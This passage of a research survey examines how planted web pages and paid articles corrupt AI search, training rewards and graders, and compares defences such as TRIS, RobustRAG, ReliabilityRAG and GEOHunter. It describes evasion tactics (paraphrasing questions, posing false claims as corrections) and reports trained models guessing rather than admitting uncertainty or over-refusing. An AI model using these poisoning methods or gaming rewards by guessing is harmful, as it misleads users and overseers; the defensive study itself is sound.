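It also became less willing to say that it didn't know. When the researchers removed the evidence for an answer, the base model declined to answer 47% of the time, and after 100 training steps the trained versions did so only 3% to 14% of the time. A wrong answer and a refusal both earned 0, so guessing cost nothing. If a wrong answer instead costs λ and a refusal still earns 0, a model that has probability p of being right gains by answering only when:

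p > λ / (1 + λ)

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

A penalty can also teach the model to refuse questions it could answer. A widely used training method rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, so in a group where every attempt either failed or refused, a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. With a penalty of only 0.1, the model refused 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Yang and colleagues removed the rescaling and gave the model extra reward for finding the passage that settles a question. These changes and some preparatory training on worked examples cut the share of overturned answers to about 30%. But to give the extra reward, the developer has to know which passage settles each question, which is rarely possible on the live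 web.

### Graders that read what outsiders wrote

Many training questions have no known correct answer to check against. For these, developers can use a grader, a language model that scores answers against written criteria, sometimes after searching for information. An outsider's web page can affect the score if the grader finds it in a search. Its text can also reach the grader inside the answer, for instance when the answer quotes the page at length.

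A planted page is most dangerous when the model and the grader search the same index. Suppose the page turns up in 30% of searches on its subject. If the grader searched independently of the model, both would see the page in about 9% of cases. If they run nearly the same search on the same index, both see it in close to 30%. The model then takes the false answer from the page, and the grader uses the same page to confirm it. Training rewards that answer, and the model may keep giving it after the page is gone.

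That argument is also an inference, and it leaves open how often planted text changes a grader's score. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) measured a related effect in research agents that were writing answers. None of them reached the chosen false conclusion without planted documents, but they reached it 54.7% of the time on average with one misleading document, and 58% to 61% of the time with two to five. A grader does similar work when it checks a claim against the web, but it may be more careful because its task is to find errors, so the 54.7% shouldn't be used as a grader's error rate.

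Operators can measure how much planted pages change their own grader's scores with the same matched comparison used for a document store. They grade a set of answers that staff know to be wrong twice under ordinary conditions, then again with a harmless planted page supporting each answer. If 4 of 200 scores differ between the two ordinary runs and 20 differ once the pages are added, the pages probably changed about 8% of the scores.

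Reinforcement learning can amplify a small scoring bias, as Duan and colleagues found with reward models, so even an accurate measurement would understate the effect on training. The simplest protection is for the developer to fix the grader's reference material before training begins, although that material goes out of date.

### Records that make tracing possible

If an operator learns that a site carried planted text, finding out what the site affected takes different records for each kind of training.

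| Type of training | What to record | What an auditor can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Address, date fetched, the text itself, its hash, and whether it came from the main page or the comments | Find every copy of the planted text and the models trained on it |
| Reinforcement learning with search | Each query, the results as the model saw them, the answer and the reward | List the rewarded answers that relied on the site |
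| Scoring by a grader | The grader's version, its instructions, the pages it looked up and the score | Score the affected answers again without the site |

Recording a page's address isn't enough to show what an agent read, since the page may have changed. Storing the text is affordable. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested read at most 12 short passages per attempt. At 1 kilobyte per passage, the text from a million attempts would take up 12 gigabytes. If an agent read 12 whole pages of 100 kilobytes each per attempt, the total would be 1.2 terabytes.

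Dates help an auditor judge whether a text was planted. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so an auditor can check whether editors removed a passage soon after the training copy was made. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as a higher risk. Most new comments are genuine, so this narrows the search but doesn't show which ones were planted.

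Developers who combine several reward signals also need to log each one separately. A combined score of 0.8 could be the average of 1.0 from a grader and 0.6 from user ratings, or the reverse. If developers later find that the grader relied on a planted page, they need the separate scores to tell which answers to check.

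## Screening retrieved documents and limiting their effect

Good records let an operator trace planted text after it has changed an answer. To stop it sooner, the operator can check a document when it enters the corpus, when the system retrieves it, and when the model writes the answer. Checks at entry take little work because they run once per document, but they can't take the user's question into account. Later checks can compare a document with others retrieved for the same question, but they add work to every question.

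### Before a document enters the corpus

The simplest check is a list of approved sources. The owner of a private document store can accept documents only from named staff and suppliers, and a search tool can limit medical questions to a vetted set of sites. Such a list works like TrustRank's seed sites and, like them, fails when an approved source passes on someone else's material. It also excludes first-hand accounts such as forum posts.

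A softer version gives each source a weight. Tran and colleagues list RAGRank, which adds a source's authority to the retrieval score, but they give no results for it. If an operator multiplies similarity by authority, a planted page with a similarity of 0.90 and an authority of 0.7 scores 0.63. In the earlier refund example, that page would miss the top five if the store covered refunds well, because the fifth-place score is 0.71. It would still get in if the store had only two pages on refunds, because the fifth-place score is then 0.40.

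Provenance is a record of who supplied a document, when and by what route. The operator needs it later to count publishers instead of pages, though recording it doesn't block any documents. The record should also include the age and posting history of the supplying account.

Operators can also strip out text that a page's code hides from human readers, which removes some prompt injections at almost no cost.

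### Filters on retrieved text

Filters for odd writing do as badly on whole web pages as they did on forum comments in the Cornell Tech test. Li and colleagues set a perplexity limit that about 99% of 120 honest pages stayed under. On new pages, the filter flagged 4.5% of the honest ones (252 of 5,544) but only 2.4% of those an attacker had rewritten (15 of 616).

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks on the 50 documents that a system retrieves for each question:

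- **Clustering.** A second encoder, different from the retriever's, turns the documents into lists of numbers. TRIS sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps only the largest.
- **Overlap.** TRIS drops any document whose first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question. The attack of Zou and colleagues puts the question at the start of each planted text so that the retriever ranks it highly.
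- **Consistency.** A language model answers the question from memory, then reads each document separately. TRIS drops documents that clearly contradict the model's answer, unless they show evidence of a legitimate update.

The recommended setting uses clustering and overlap, and runs the slow consistency check only when those two disagree. The main test used five planted texts per question, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

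| Question set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS | Accuracy, no attack and no defence | Accuracy, attack and no defence | Accuracy, attack and TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 33% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 13% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 32% | 76% |

These results depend heavily on the overlap check. On Natural Questions, that check alone cut attack success from 67% to 4%, while clustering alone cut it only to 33%. An attacker who knows about the check can paraphrase the question instead of repeating it. When Bin Munir and colleagues tested this, almost all the paraphrased texts still reached the top 50, and the overlap check caught practically none of them. The attack succeeded on 45% of questions without a defence, 32% with clustering and overlap, and 15% with the consistency check always on. Keeping the consistency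 check on added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

Clustering was imprecise in the same test. It removed about 17 of the 50 documents per question, including only about half of the planted ones and about a third of the others. The gain didn't come from the second encoder either, since using the retriever's own encoder instead made no statistically detectable difference.

The consistency check works only where the model already knows the answer. In a small test on ten questions about events after the model's training, it gave no verdict on any question and removed no documents. This avoids discarding honest documents, but it leaves the system without this protection on new subjects, where people most need retrieval.

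TRIS also needs a long list of documents. With only five, attacks succeeded between 85% and 93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues blame unreliable clusters, but TRIS's fallback seems at least as likely a cause. Five planted texts can fill all five places, and TRIS passes every document to the model if its checks reject them all.

The TRIS evaluation did not include an attacker who knew the second encoder or the overlap limit. Its accuracy figures come from runs under attack, so they don't measure how much the filters reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking.

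### Near-duplicates and reranking

An operator who finds a group of similar documents has to decide whether they agree independently or are copies. Suppose a search returns ten pages, six of them near-copies of one article. A filter that keeps the largest group passes on those six and drops the other four, while a filter that removes duplicates keeps one of the six and all of the other four. An operator worried about paid articles spread across many portals should remove duplicates before looking for agreement. Removing duplicates won't help much if the attacker has a language model write each version from scratch.

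Reranking moves suspicious documents down the list instead of deleting them. Tran and colleagues describe GRADA, which links similar documents in a graph and uses those links to push planted ones below the cut-off. A reranker that scores documents higher for resembling others has the same problem as clustering, since planted documents resemble one another.

Li and colleagues' system, GEO Defender, uses a reranker trained to recognise the writing style of web pages that have been reworded to suit AI search tools without changing the facts. They trained a small add-on to an existing reranker with 36 examples, teaching it to rank the original page, and another honest page on the subject, above the reworded one. They also built a library of written advice on which sources to rely on, which goes into the model's prompt.

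Tests of GEO Defender put one reworded page among ten candidates and passed the best five to the model. An attack succeeded if the answer cited the reworded page. Without a defence, that page reached the model for 56% of questions, and the answer cited it in about nine out of ten of those cases. GEO Defender cut the average attack success rate across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 50.3% to 6.2%. A fixed warning in the prompt cut it only to 47.0%.

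On GPT-5.5, the reranker and the library each reduced attack success from 45% to 10% when used alone. With the reranker, answers cited 99% as many honest pages as they did with no attack, but with the library they cited only 78% as many. If an operator can add only one part, the reranker is the better choice.

A GPT-5.5 judge rated defended answers about as good on average as undefended answers from clean pages, though GPT-5.5's own answers got slightly worse. GEO Defender also worked against four rewriting methods absent from its training, but Li and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defence and wrote to get past it.

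A more basic problem is that the experiment treated every reworded page as an attack. The reranker therefore learned to demote a style that honest publishers may also use when they add statistics and quotations to a page. An operator should test the reranker on honestly optimised pages before relying on it.

### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG is designed for cases where bad documents get past the defences described so far, which try to keep them away from the model. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) have the model answer the question separately from each document and then combine the answers, so a planted document can corrupt only the answer based on it.

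For a multiple-choice question, the system can combine the answers by majority vote. Suppose a system retrieves ten pages to find out how long a shop accepts returns. The correct answer is 30 days, but two honest pages list an old limit of 14 days and one doesn't mention a limit. An attacker plants pages that also list 14 days, and each one replaces the lowest-ranked honest page, which in this example lists 30 days.

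| Planted pages | Honest votes for 30 days | Honest votes for 14 days | Total for 14 days | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 30 days |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 30 days |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 30 days |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 14 days |

The vote is safe if the winner's lead among the remaining honest pages is larger than the number of planted pages. With two planted pages, the lead is three, so nothing written on those two pages can change the result. With three, the lead is only two, so the result is no longer guaranteed. Even if all the honest pages agree, the guarantee ends when five of the ten pages are planted.

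The operator sees only the totals and so can't distinguish the last two rows, where the result is 5 to 4 for the right answer in one and for the wrong answer in the other. In live use, if the winning answer leads by more than the number of planted pages the operator wants to allow for, the honest pages alone would have chosen it too. A 7 to 2 result passes this test for up to four planted pages, but a 5 to 4 result doesn't pass it for even one.

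Most answers aren't multiple choice, so Xiang and colleagues offer two other ways to combine them. One extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that enough answers share, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. In their short-answer setting, if the model gets an answer from all ten pages, a keyword must appear in at least two of those answers, so a single planted page can't introduce a new one. The other builds the answer word by word. The model reads each page separately and gives each possible next word a probability, and the method adds these up across pages. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so two planted pages can narrow the gap between the top two words' totals by at most 2.

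The calculated guarantee is for one planted page among ten. Depending on the model and method, 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer ones were certain to be answered correctly, whatever the planted page said. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence completely. The calculation needs clean pages and the right answer, so it gives a figure for a test set and can't certify an individual live answer.

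The method can still answer a question correctly under attack without a guarantee. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, the keyword method guaranteed correct answers to 38% of the questions with one model, but it answered 72% correctly when Xiang and colleagues planted false text. It reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 15%.

Answering this way took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. With no attack, accuracy on short questions usually stayed within a few points. Quality fell more on long answers. With Mistral, a judge's score for short biographies fell from 78.4 to 64.8 under the keyword method, which keeps only the keywords. The method also suits questions that one page can answer, but not those that need facts from several.

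### One author, several votes

RobustRAG's guarantee holds only up to a set number of bad documents, and an attacker can publish several. Suppose one agency wrote six of the ten retrieved pages and four independent publishers wrote the rest. The agency wins 6 to 4 if each page gets one vote, but loses 4 to 1 if the operator gives each author one vote.

That depends on finding out who wrote what. If the operator links only three of the agency's six pages, those three share one vote and the other three keep one each, so the result is a 4 to 4 tie. Linking a fourth page gives the independent publishers a 4 to 3 majority. Honest sources can lose votes too. If three of the four independent publishers copied the same press release, the four have only two votes in total, and the operator must link all six of the agency's pages for them to win.

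RobustRAG can put several pages into a group and have the model answer once per group. Xiang and colleagues group pages that are next to each other in the ranking, which improves the answers but weakens the guarantee, because fewer groups are left to outvote a bad one. An operator could instead group all the pages from one publisher, which would turn the limit on bad pages into a limit on bad publishers. Xiang and colleagues did not test this.

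### Finding the largest set of pages that don't conflict

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the separate answers but uses them only to select documents. A second model compares each pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. The language model reads the selected documents together, so it can write a long answer without losing their details.

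The main results are for prompt injection, and Shen and colleagues report a similar pattern for false claims. The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini with one planted document among ten. For the biographies, the planted document came last, the position that did the most damage to the undefended system.

| Test | System | Score with no attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, planted document ranked first | No defence | 77 | 49 |
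| | RobustRAG | 71 | 68 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 |
| Biographies, planted document ranked last | No defence | 81 | 10 |
| | RobustRAG | 61 | 61 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG's advantage over RobustRAG is therefore mostly in the quality of its ordinary answers, especially long ones.

Its guarantee is weaker. It holds only if at most a fifth of the documents are bad, the contradiction test rarely makes mistakes, and there are enough documents. But the more documents there are, the lower the test's error rate must be. With eight honest documents, the test must wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time, and with 40, less than 1.25%. The model that Shen and colleagues use for the test is about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark, but some of its errors there would be harmless here, so it is unclear whether it meets this condition.

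The test also relies on a planted document contradicting the honest ones. A page that recommends another antivirus program may not contradict pages that recommend different ones, so the largest consistent set could include it. The main experiments used two standard attacks, neither designed to avoid contradictions.

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues sample documents, favouring those that rank higher. With 50 documents, the top one is about 175 times as likely to be drawn each time as the last. Over their 40 draws, the top document almost always appears and the last appears about 2% of the time. With Mistral, accuracy on RealtimeQA stayed at 72% when the planted document ranked last, but fell to 54% when it ranked first.

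Xiang and colleagues disagree that rank is a sign of reliability, because attackers can manipulate it. Each position makes sense in a different setting. A web search engine ranks pages partly by signals that are hard to fake, so a high rank is some evidence of reliability. A private store usually ranks documents by similarity to the question, and in the TRIS experiments a planted text ranked first for every question before filtering.

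### How far the results compare

The four systems faced different attacks, and their measures of success differ too.

| System | Attack | Result before and after | Cost with no attack | Attacker who knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keyword method | One false page among ten | Attack success 80% to 15% | Accuracy 69% to 71%, so none on short questions | Yes, the guarantee covers one |
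| ReliabilityRAG | One planted instruction, ranked first of ten | Accuracy under attack 49% to 70% | Accuracy 77% to 76% | Not in the main experiments |
| TRIS | Five false texts per question, 50 documents retrieved | Attack success 67% to 3% | Not measured | Paraphrasing only: 45% to 32%, or 15% with the consistency check |
| GEO Defender | One reworded page among ten | Attack success 50% to 6% | Not measured separately | No |

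A system's settings can matter as much as the choice of system. In their main comparison, Bin Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG that got only 5% of HotpotQA answers right. In a smaller test of 30 questions with a better threshold, it got 67% right and attacks succeeded 3% of the time, both better than TRIS. The researchers also found no clear difference between TRIS and TrustRAG, a rival filter, once they switched on TrustRAG's consistency check. They withdrew their claim that TRIS does better against an attacker who adapts.

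Only RobustRAG's result holds regardless of what the planted pages contain, but it still requires a limit on how many pages are planted.

### When agreement is misleading

Most of these methods treat agreement among documents as evidence, which is reasonable only if the documents are independent. Suppose a system retrieves ten pages per question, and an attacker has planted 10% of all the pages it retrieves. If the planted pages turned up at random, they would fill at least half the places for about 0.16% of questions. But a campaign concentrates on its chosen subjects. If the planted pages filled half the places for 20% of questions and none for the others, their overall share would still be 10%, and the attacker could manipulate the vote on all of those questions.

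An obscure subject may have no honest pages to count. Xiang and colleagues say that useful honest pages must outnumber malicious ones, or even a person couldn't answer correctly from the documents alone. Liu and colleagues invented a snack shop, so any vote among pages about it would have been unanimous. In such cases, the safest response is to tell the user that every page comes from one publisher, or that the system can't establish whether the publishers are connected.

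Counting can also discard a correct minority. Suppose one retrieved page reports that a regulator has just recalled an electric heater, while nine older reviews call the heater safe. RobustRAG would guarantee the out-of-date answer, and ReliabilityRAG would drop the page about the recall because it contradicts the reviews.

Making an exception for recent corrections gives attackers another opening. TRIS's consistency check keeps a contradictory document if it appears to be a legitimate update. Lu and colleagues presented their planted claims as recent corrections, an attack the TRIS experiments didn't include. Operators can't tell from a page's wording whether a correction is real, so they have to check who published it. For subjects such as recalls and medicine doses, it is worth keeping a short list of official sources that can overrule any number of other pages.

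### Choosing a combination

For a small private store, the most useful measures are probably controlling who can add documents and limiting each supplier to one vote. A web search tool has less control over who adds pages, so it depends more on removing duplicates, grouping pages by publisher and answering from each group separately. ReliabilityRAG's approach of selecting documents and then reading them together suits long answers.

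Adding every available check can let more attacks succeed. Attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 9% of the time with all three TRIS checks always on, but 3% of the time with only clustering and overlap, because the consistency check also discarded honest documents. Operators should run the earlier matched comparison on the whole combination of checks, and some of the planted documents should be written by someone who knows how the checks work.

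| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source list | Material from unknown sites and suppliers | False material that an approved source passes on | Loses new publishers and first-hand accounts |
| Provenance records | Nothing alone, but they let the operator count publishers | Publishers that hide a common owner | Storage, and staff time to fill gaps |
| Removing hidden text | Instructions that human readers can't see | Claims in plain view | Very little |
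| Perplexity filter | Garbled text | Fluent text, including 601 of 616 reworded pages | Flagged 4.5% of honest pages |
| Overlap check | Texts that open by repeating the question | Paraphrased texts | About 8 milliseconds per question |
| Removing near-duplicates | One article on many sites | Freshly worded versions | May drop the more accurate of two similar pages |
| Keeping the largest cluster | Some planted outliers | A planted majority, and half of the paraphrased texts in TRIS | About a third of the other documents in TRIS |
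| Reranker trained on reworded pages | Pages reworded to suit AI search | Possibly attackers who adapt, since nobody has tested them | May demote honest pages in the same style |
| Consistency with the model's memory | Claims that contradict what the model learned | New subjects and, probably, false corrections | 16 to 19 seconds per question if always on |
| Separate answers, then a vote | Any planted text, if the honest lead is large enough | One party with many pages, and a correct minority | 1.16 to 3.65 times as long, and poorer long answers |
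| Largest set without contradictions | A minority that contradicts the rest | Claims that add to honest pages without contradicting them, and a correct minority | One model call per document, and 45 comparisons for ten documents |

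## Finding coordinated campaigns through accounts and links

Giving each publisher one vote works only if the operator knows which pages come from the same publisher, and people running a campaign try to hide that. Even if each article is fluent, plausible and accurate, investigators can still connect the accounts by comparing which clients they promote, whose headlines they reuse and when they post.

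### What a single article gives away

*GEO-Flag* (2026) presents a detector that reads one page at a time and estimates whether somebody has optimized it for AI search. It had more trouble with pages that a person had optimized or that contained only a few changes. A flagged page isn't necessarily false or harmful.

Careless publishers make coordinated campaigns easier to find. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 sites of an AI-written propaganda network and found fragments of the language model's instructions on 50 of them. One leftover checklist included a note that the article was positive about Vladimir Putin. These fragments are strong evidence, but publishers can avoid leaving them by searching the text before posting it.

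### From two purchased articles to 3,755 accounts

Tang and colleagues, the UCLA and Georgia Tech team behind GEOHunter, began with two articles they had ordered from a commercial GEO vendor to promote an invented company. These were the only articles they could be sure were paid for. One appeared on Bilibili, a Chinese video platform that also hosts articles, and the other on 360kuai, a publishing platform run by the search company Qihoo 360. The researchers later added Baidu's platform, Baijiahao, starting from client names they had found on Bilibili.

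A paid article has to name the client, so searching for that name can find other accounts paid to promote it. GEOHunter collects an account's past articles, uses a language model to pick out likely client names from the titles, drops names that ordinary writers often mention, and searches the platform for the rest. Searching for a famous soft drink would return thousands of unrelated accounts, whereas searching for an obscure brand of liver tablets returns mostly paid ones. GEOHunter then repeats the process with the accounts that pass the test below.

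To pass, an account must have published in 2025 or later and show at least one of three signals:

- It promotes at least two clients.
- It shares a title with another account that promotes the same client. The titles can be identical, or at least half of all the four-character sequences in the two titles can appear in both.
- It posts about a client within a day of at least two other accounts that do the same.

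On Bilibili, searches for 461 names found 8,525 accounts. Of these, 3,574 had been active in 2025 or later, and 2,397 passed. Across the three platforms, 3,755 accounts passed. The researchers stopped searching a platform when fewer than 15% of the accounts in recent results were new members of the network. They estimate, based on how often different searches returned the same accounts, that they found about 66% of the reachable network accounts on Bilibili, 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai.

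The researchers then collected the articles of 2,016 accounts and set aside 31 genuine news outlets. The remaining 1,985 accounts had published 466,357 articles that the researchers classed as paid placements. That number is rough because only 11% of those articles name an identified client in the title, and the researchers inferred the rest, mostly from the form of the title or with a trained classifier. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with the labels on 89% of them, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

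### What 92.3% accuracy means here

To test the three signals, an annotator read the complete article lists of a sample of Bilibili accounts without seeing which signals each account showed. The annotator reached a definite verdict on 72 accounts.

| Annotator's verdict | GEOHunter accepted | GEOHunter rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the network | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Ordinary account | 5 | 2 | 7 |

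Precision is the share of accepted accounts that belong to the network, and recall is the share of network accounts that GEOHunter accepts. Both are 60 out of 65, or 92.3%. But 65 of the 72 accounts in the sample belonged to the network, so a rule that accepted all 72 would have had a precision of 90.3% and a recall of 100%.

The test therefore shows that GEOHunter misses few network accounts, but it gives little evidence of how often it correctly rejects ordinary ones. It rejected only two of the seven ordinary accounts, and with so few accounts the true rejection rate could be from 8% to 64%. The true rate is probably higher than two in seven, because GEOHunter accepted 67% of all the active Bilibili accounts it judged. If it wrongly accepted five of every seven ordinary accounts (about 71%), it would have accepted more than 67% overall.

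False positives matter most to an operator who wants to run the rule on a whole platform. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts belong to a campaign. Even if the rule correctly cleared 64% of ordinary accounts, it would catch 46 campaign accounts and wrongly flag 342 ordinary ones, so 88% of the flagged accounts would be ordinary. GEOHunter avoids much of this problem by searching only for rare names, so most of the accounts it judges are already suspicious.

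The choice of language model mattered less. A different model proposed only 47% of the original client names, but its names still led to 92% of the accounts found with the original ones.

Accounts found by searching for a client's name may not form a single network, because the client may have hired two rival agencies. Tang and colleagues show that accounts publish in coordinated ways, but they don't identify who runs the accounts.

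### Testing shared weeks against chance

Accounts that write about the same brand sometimes post in the same week by coincidence. To account for this, Tang and colleagues measured, for each client, the share of an account's active weeks in which another account also posted about that client. They then shifted each account's calendar by a random number of weeks, moving any weeks that ran off the end back to the start, and measured again. The shift removes only the alignment between accounts, preserving how often each account posts and how its posts bunch together.

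For example, over ten weeks one account posts about a brand in weeks 1, 2 and 5, and another posts in weeks 1, 2 and 6. They share two of their three active weeks, or 67%. The average overlap across the ten possible positions of the second calendar is 0.9 weeks, or 30%. But two of those positions, including the actual one, give an overlap of two weeks, so a match this close would occur by chance one time in five. Two accounts with three active weeks each are too few to show coordination.

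In the real data, which had many more accounts and weeks, accounts for the median niche client on Bilibili shared 61.5% of their active weeks, compared with 29.4% after the random shifts. Sharing was significantly above chance for 98 of 175 clients, and about nine would have reached that level by luck. After a standard correction for multiple tests, 84 clients remained significant.

The test could have been circular, because GEOHunter selects some accounts for posting at the same time as others. The researchers repeated it without accounts selected only on that signal, and 101 of 174 clients still exceeded chance. The evidence was weaker on Baijiahao, where 16 of 106 clients remained significant after the correction, and on 360kuai, where none of 124 did and the researchers had only capped article histories.

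Copying between platforms was much faster than chance would produce. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles. Within these pairs, the second copy typically appeared 32 minutes after the first, compared with 282 days if the dates had been drawn at random from the same client's articles. The most active pair shared 737 titles and published 99% of them within an hour of each other.

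### How much the network influenced answers

Tang and colleagues next asked nine AI assistants the kind of question the articles were written for, such as which brand of road bike to buy. They ran each of ten questions up to three times on each assistant and traced the cited pages. Answers to the nine questions about a product or service category cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve.

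| Standard | Which cited pages count | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Pages by an account in the network | 4.5% |
| Extended | Also pages elsewhere whose title matches a network article for the same client, or whose byline names a network account | 7.2% |
| Broad | Also any page that names the client | 20% |

The strict figure leaves out copies on sites that the researchers didn't search, so it is probably too low. The broad figure is too high because it includes genuine reviews and news. Removing false matches and pages by real news outlets lowers the two smaller figures to 3.9% and 5.8%.

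Network accounts supplied 18% of the pages cited by Baidu's Wenxin and none of those cited by DeepSeek. Citation rates also differed greatly by platform. Of the accounts that had written for the clients in question, assistants cited 13 of 62 on Baijiahao and 4 of 391 on Bilibili.

A separate test covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. Eight assistants named the client in 52% of 334 answers and the leading brand in the same category in 68%. The comparison doesn't show how much the paid articles helped, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named these clients without them, and some clients also had independent coverage. With only 14 questions, the gap between client and leader could plausibly be anywhere from 37 points in the leader's favour to 7 in the client's.

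Publishing more articles didn't make a client more likely to be named. A second test, of 40 other clients, found the same. In that test, the assistants named clients in 13 of 30 answers for the quarter with the most articles, 11 of 30 for the quarter with the fewest, and 16 of 59 for those in between. Every client in both tests already had articles in the network, so the tests don't show that the articles are useless. A few well-placed articles might be enough, or the articles might matter much less than the client's category. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation, and in at most 17% in four, including cat food.

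Answers named the client in 59% of cases when a cited page mentioned it and in 15% when none did. This is an association too, because a well-known brand is more likely to appear in both the pages and the answer. Testing for a causal effect would require publishing articles for some randomly chosen brands and not for others. Liu and colleagues came closest to this with their posts about invented subjects, but those posts had no competition.

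The bicycle campaign shows how a claim can spread from a network's articles into AI answers. The articles rank road-bike makers as one "king" and four "queens", with the client as king. Wenxin repeated this in two of three answers. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. Assistants also reported unfavourable facts on record. When asked whether a stock-advice firm in the network was reliable, they mentioned its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers.

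The researchers tested ChatGPT through an interface to GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, and Gemini through Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models were well behind the newest ones in late 2026. The researchers also ran every question from the United States, which may have changed what the Chinese assistants retrieved.

### The network changed its articles, and its accounts kept posting

The Chinese consumer-rights broadcast of March 2026 used ranked lists of products as its examples. Ranked lists then became less common in the network, falling from 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. The number of accounts publishing each month did not fall after the broadcast.

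The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until the end of August, then changed format within days. In early September, 71 of its 80 new articles took other forms, many of them "corrections" that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the client's supposedly real position. Of the 27 accounts posting these, 16 had posted rankings for the same client in August. The change coincided with a regulator's bulletin against this kind of marketing, but the researchers can't tell whether the network was trying to avoid attention or its clients had started buying something else.

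A filter trained on ranked lists would have lost most of its value by September, but an investigator following the accounts would still have found the campaign. Li and colleagues' GEO Defender may share the filter's weakness because it learns a style of writing.

### The Pravda network

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network is unrelated to the newspaper of the same name. It republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers on about 150 sites in dozens of languages, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

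The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them, and as with the Chinese accounts, the most likely readers are machines. One of the network's English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, and its accounts on X had 23 followers on average.

The American Sunlight Project gave the name "LLM grooming" to the suspected tactic of flooding the web with propaganda so that language models absorb it. Its researchers wrote cautiously of the network's "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

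The evidence of intent is more direct for another Russian operation. According to iPress's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company, describe a plan to create about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany to "train" six AI platforms. These documents show what a contractor proposed, and contractors have a reason to exaggerate what they can achieve.

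### Why audits of the same network disagree

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It worded each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 34% of the 450 answers, rebutted it in 48% and gave no real answer in 18%. They linked to the network's articles in 56 answers (12%).

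Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, replied that the real problem is a shortage of good sources. They ran 13 prompts on four chatbots, four times each from Manchester and Bern, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. On a measure close to NewsGuard's, 34 answers (8%) cited the network, but only four of them used it to support a false claim.

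The prompts explain much of the difference. Five of the 13 came from NewsGuard and produced 14 citations in 160 answers, or 9%. Five others copied obscure details found only in the network's articles and produced 20 citations in 160 answers. The remaining three covered well-known claims that reputable media had already debunked, and produced no citations in 96 answers. Nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, so the result also depends on which chatbots an auditor picks.

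NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard's overall figure combines neutral questions with requests designed to produce falsehoods, so it is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would see misinformation.

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) measured how the wording of questions about the war in Ukraine, asked in five languages, affected the sources that four chatbots cited. The chatbots cited sources tied to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to slanted questions and 24% of answers to requests that demanded support for a fixed opinion. Only two links in 300 answers led to the Pravda network.

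| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | Answers | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false claims, each worded three ways | 450 | 34% repeated the claim; 12% linked to the network |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 prompts, from well-known to very obscure claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim; 8% cited the network |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 | 15 questions on the war, in five languages | 300 | 18% cited a source tied to the Russian state; two links to the network |

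Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompts, but the citations appeared only in data voids, or subjects with few credible sources. They also point out that the network translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, so it doesn't seem to choose neglected subjects on purpose.

Their figures are good evidence against the idea that chatbots routinely repeat the network's claims. Treating manipulation and data voids as alternative explanations is less convincing, because a planted article has succeeded even if it works only in a data void. But the two explanations suggest different remedies, since more reporting on neglected subjects would help even if nobody were planting articles.

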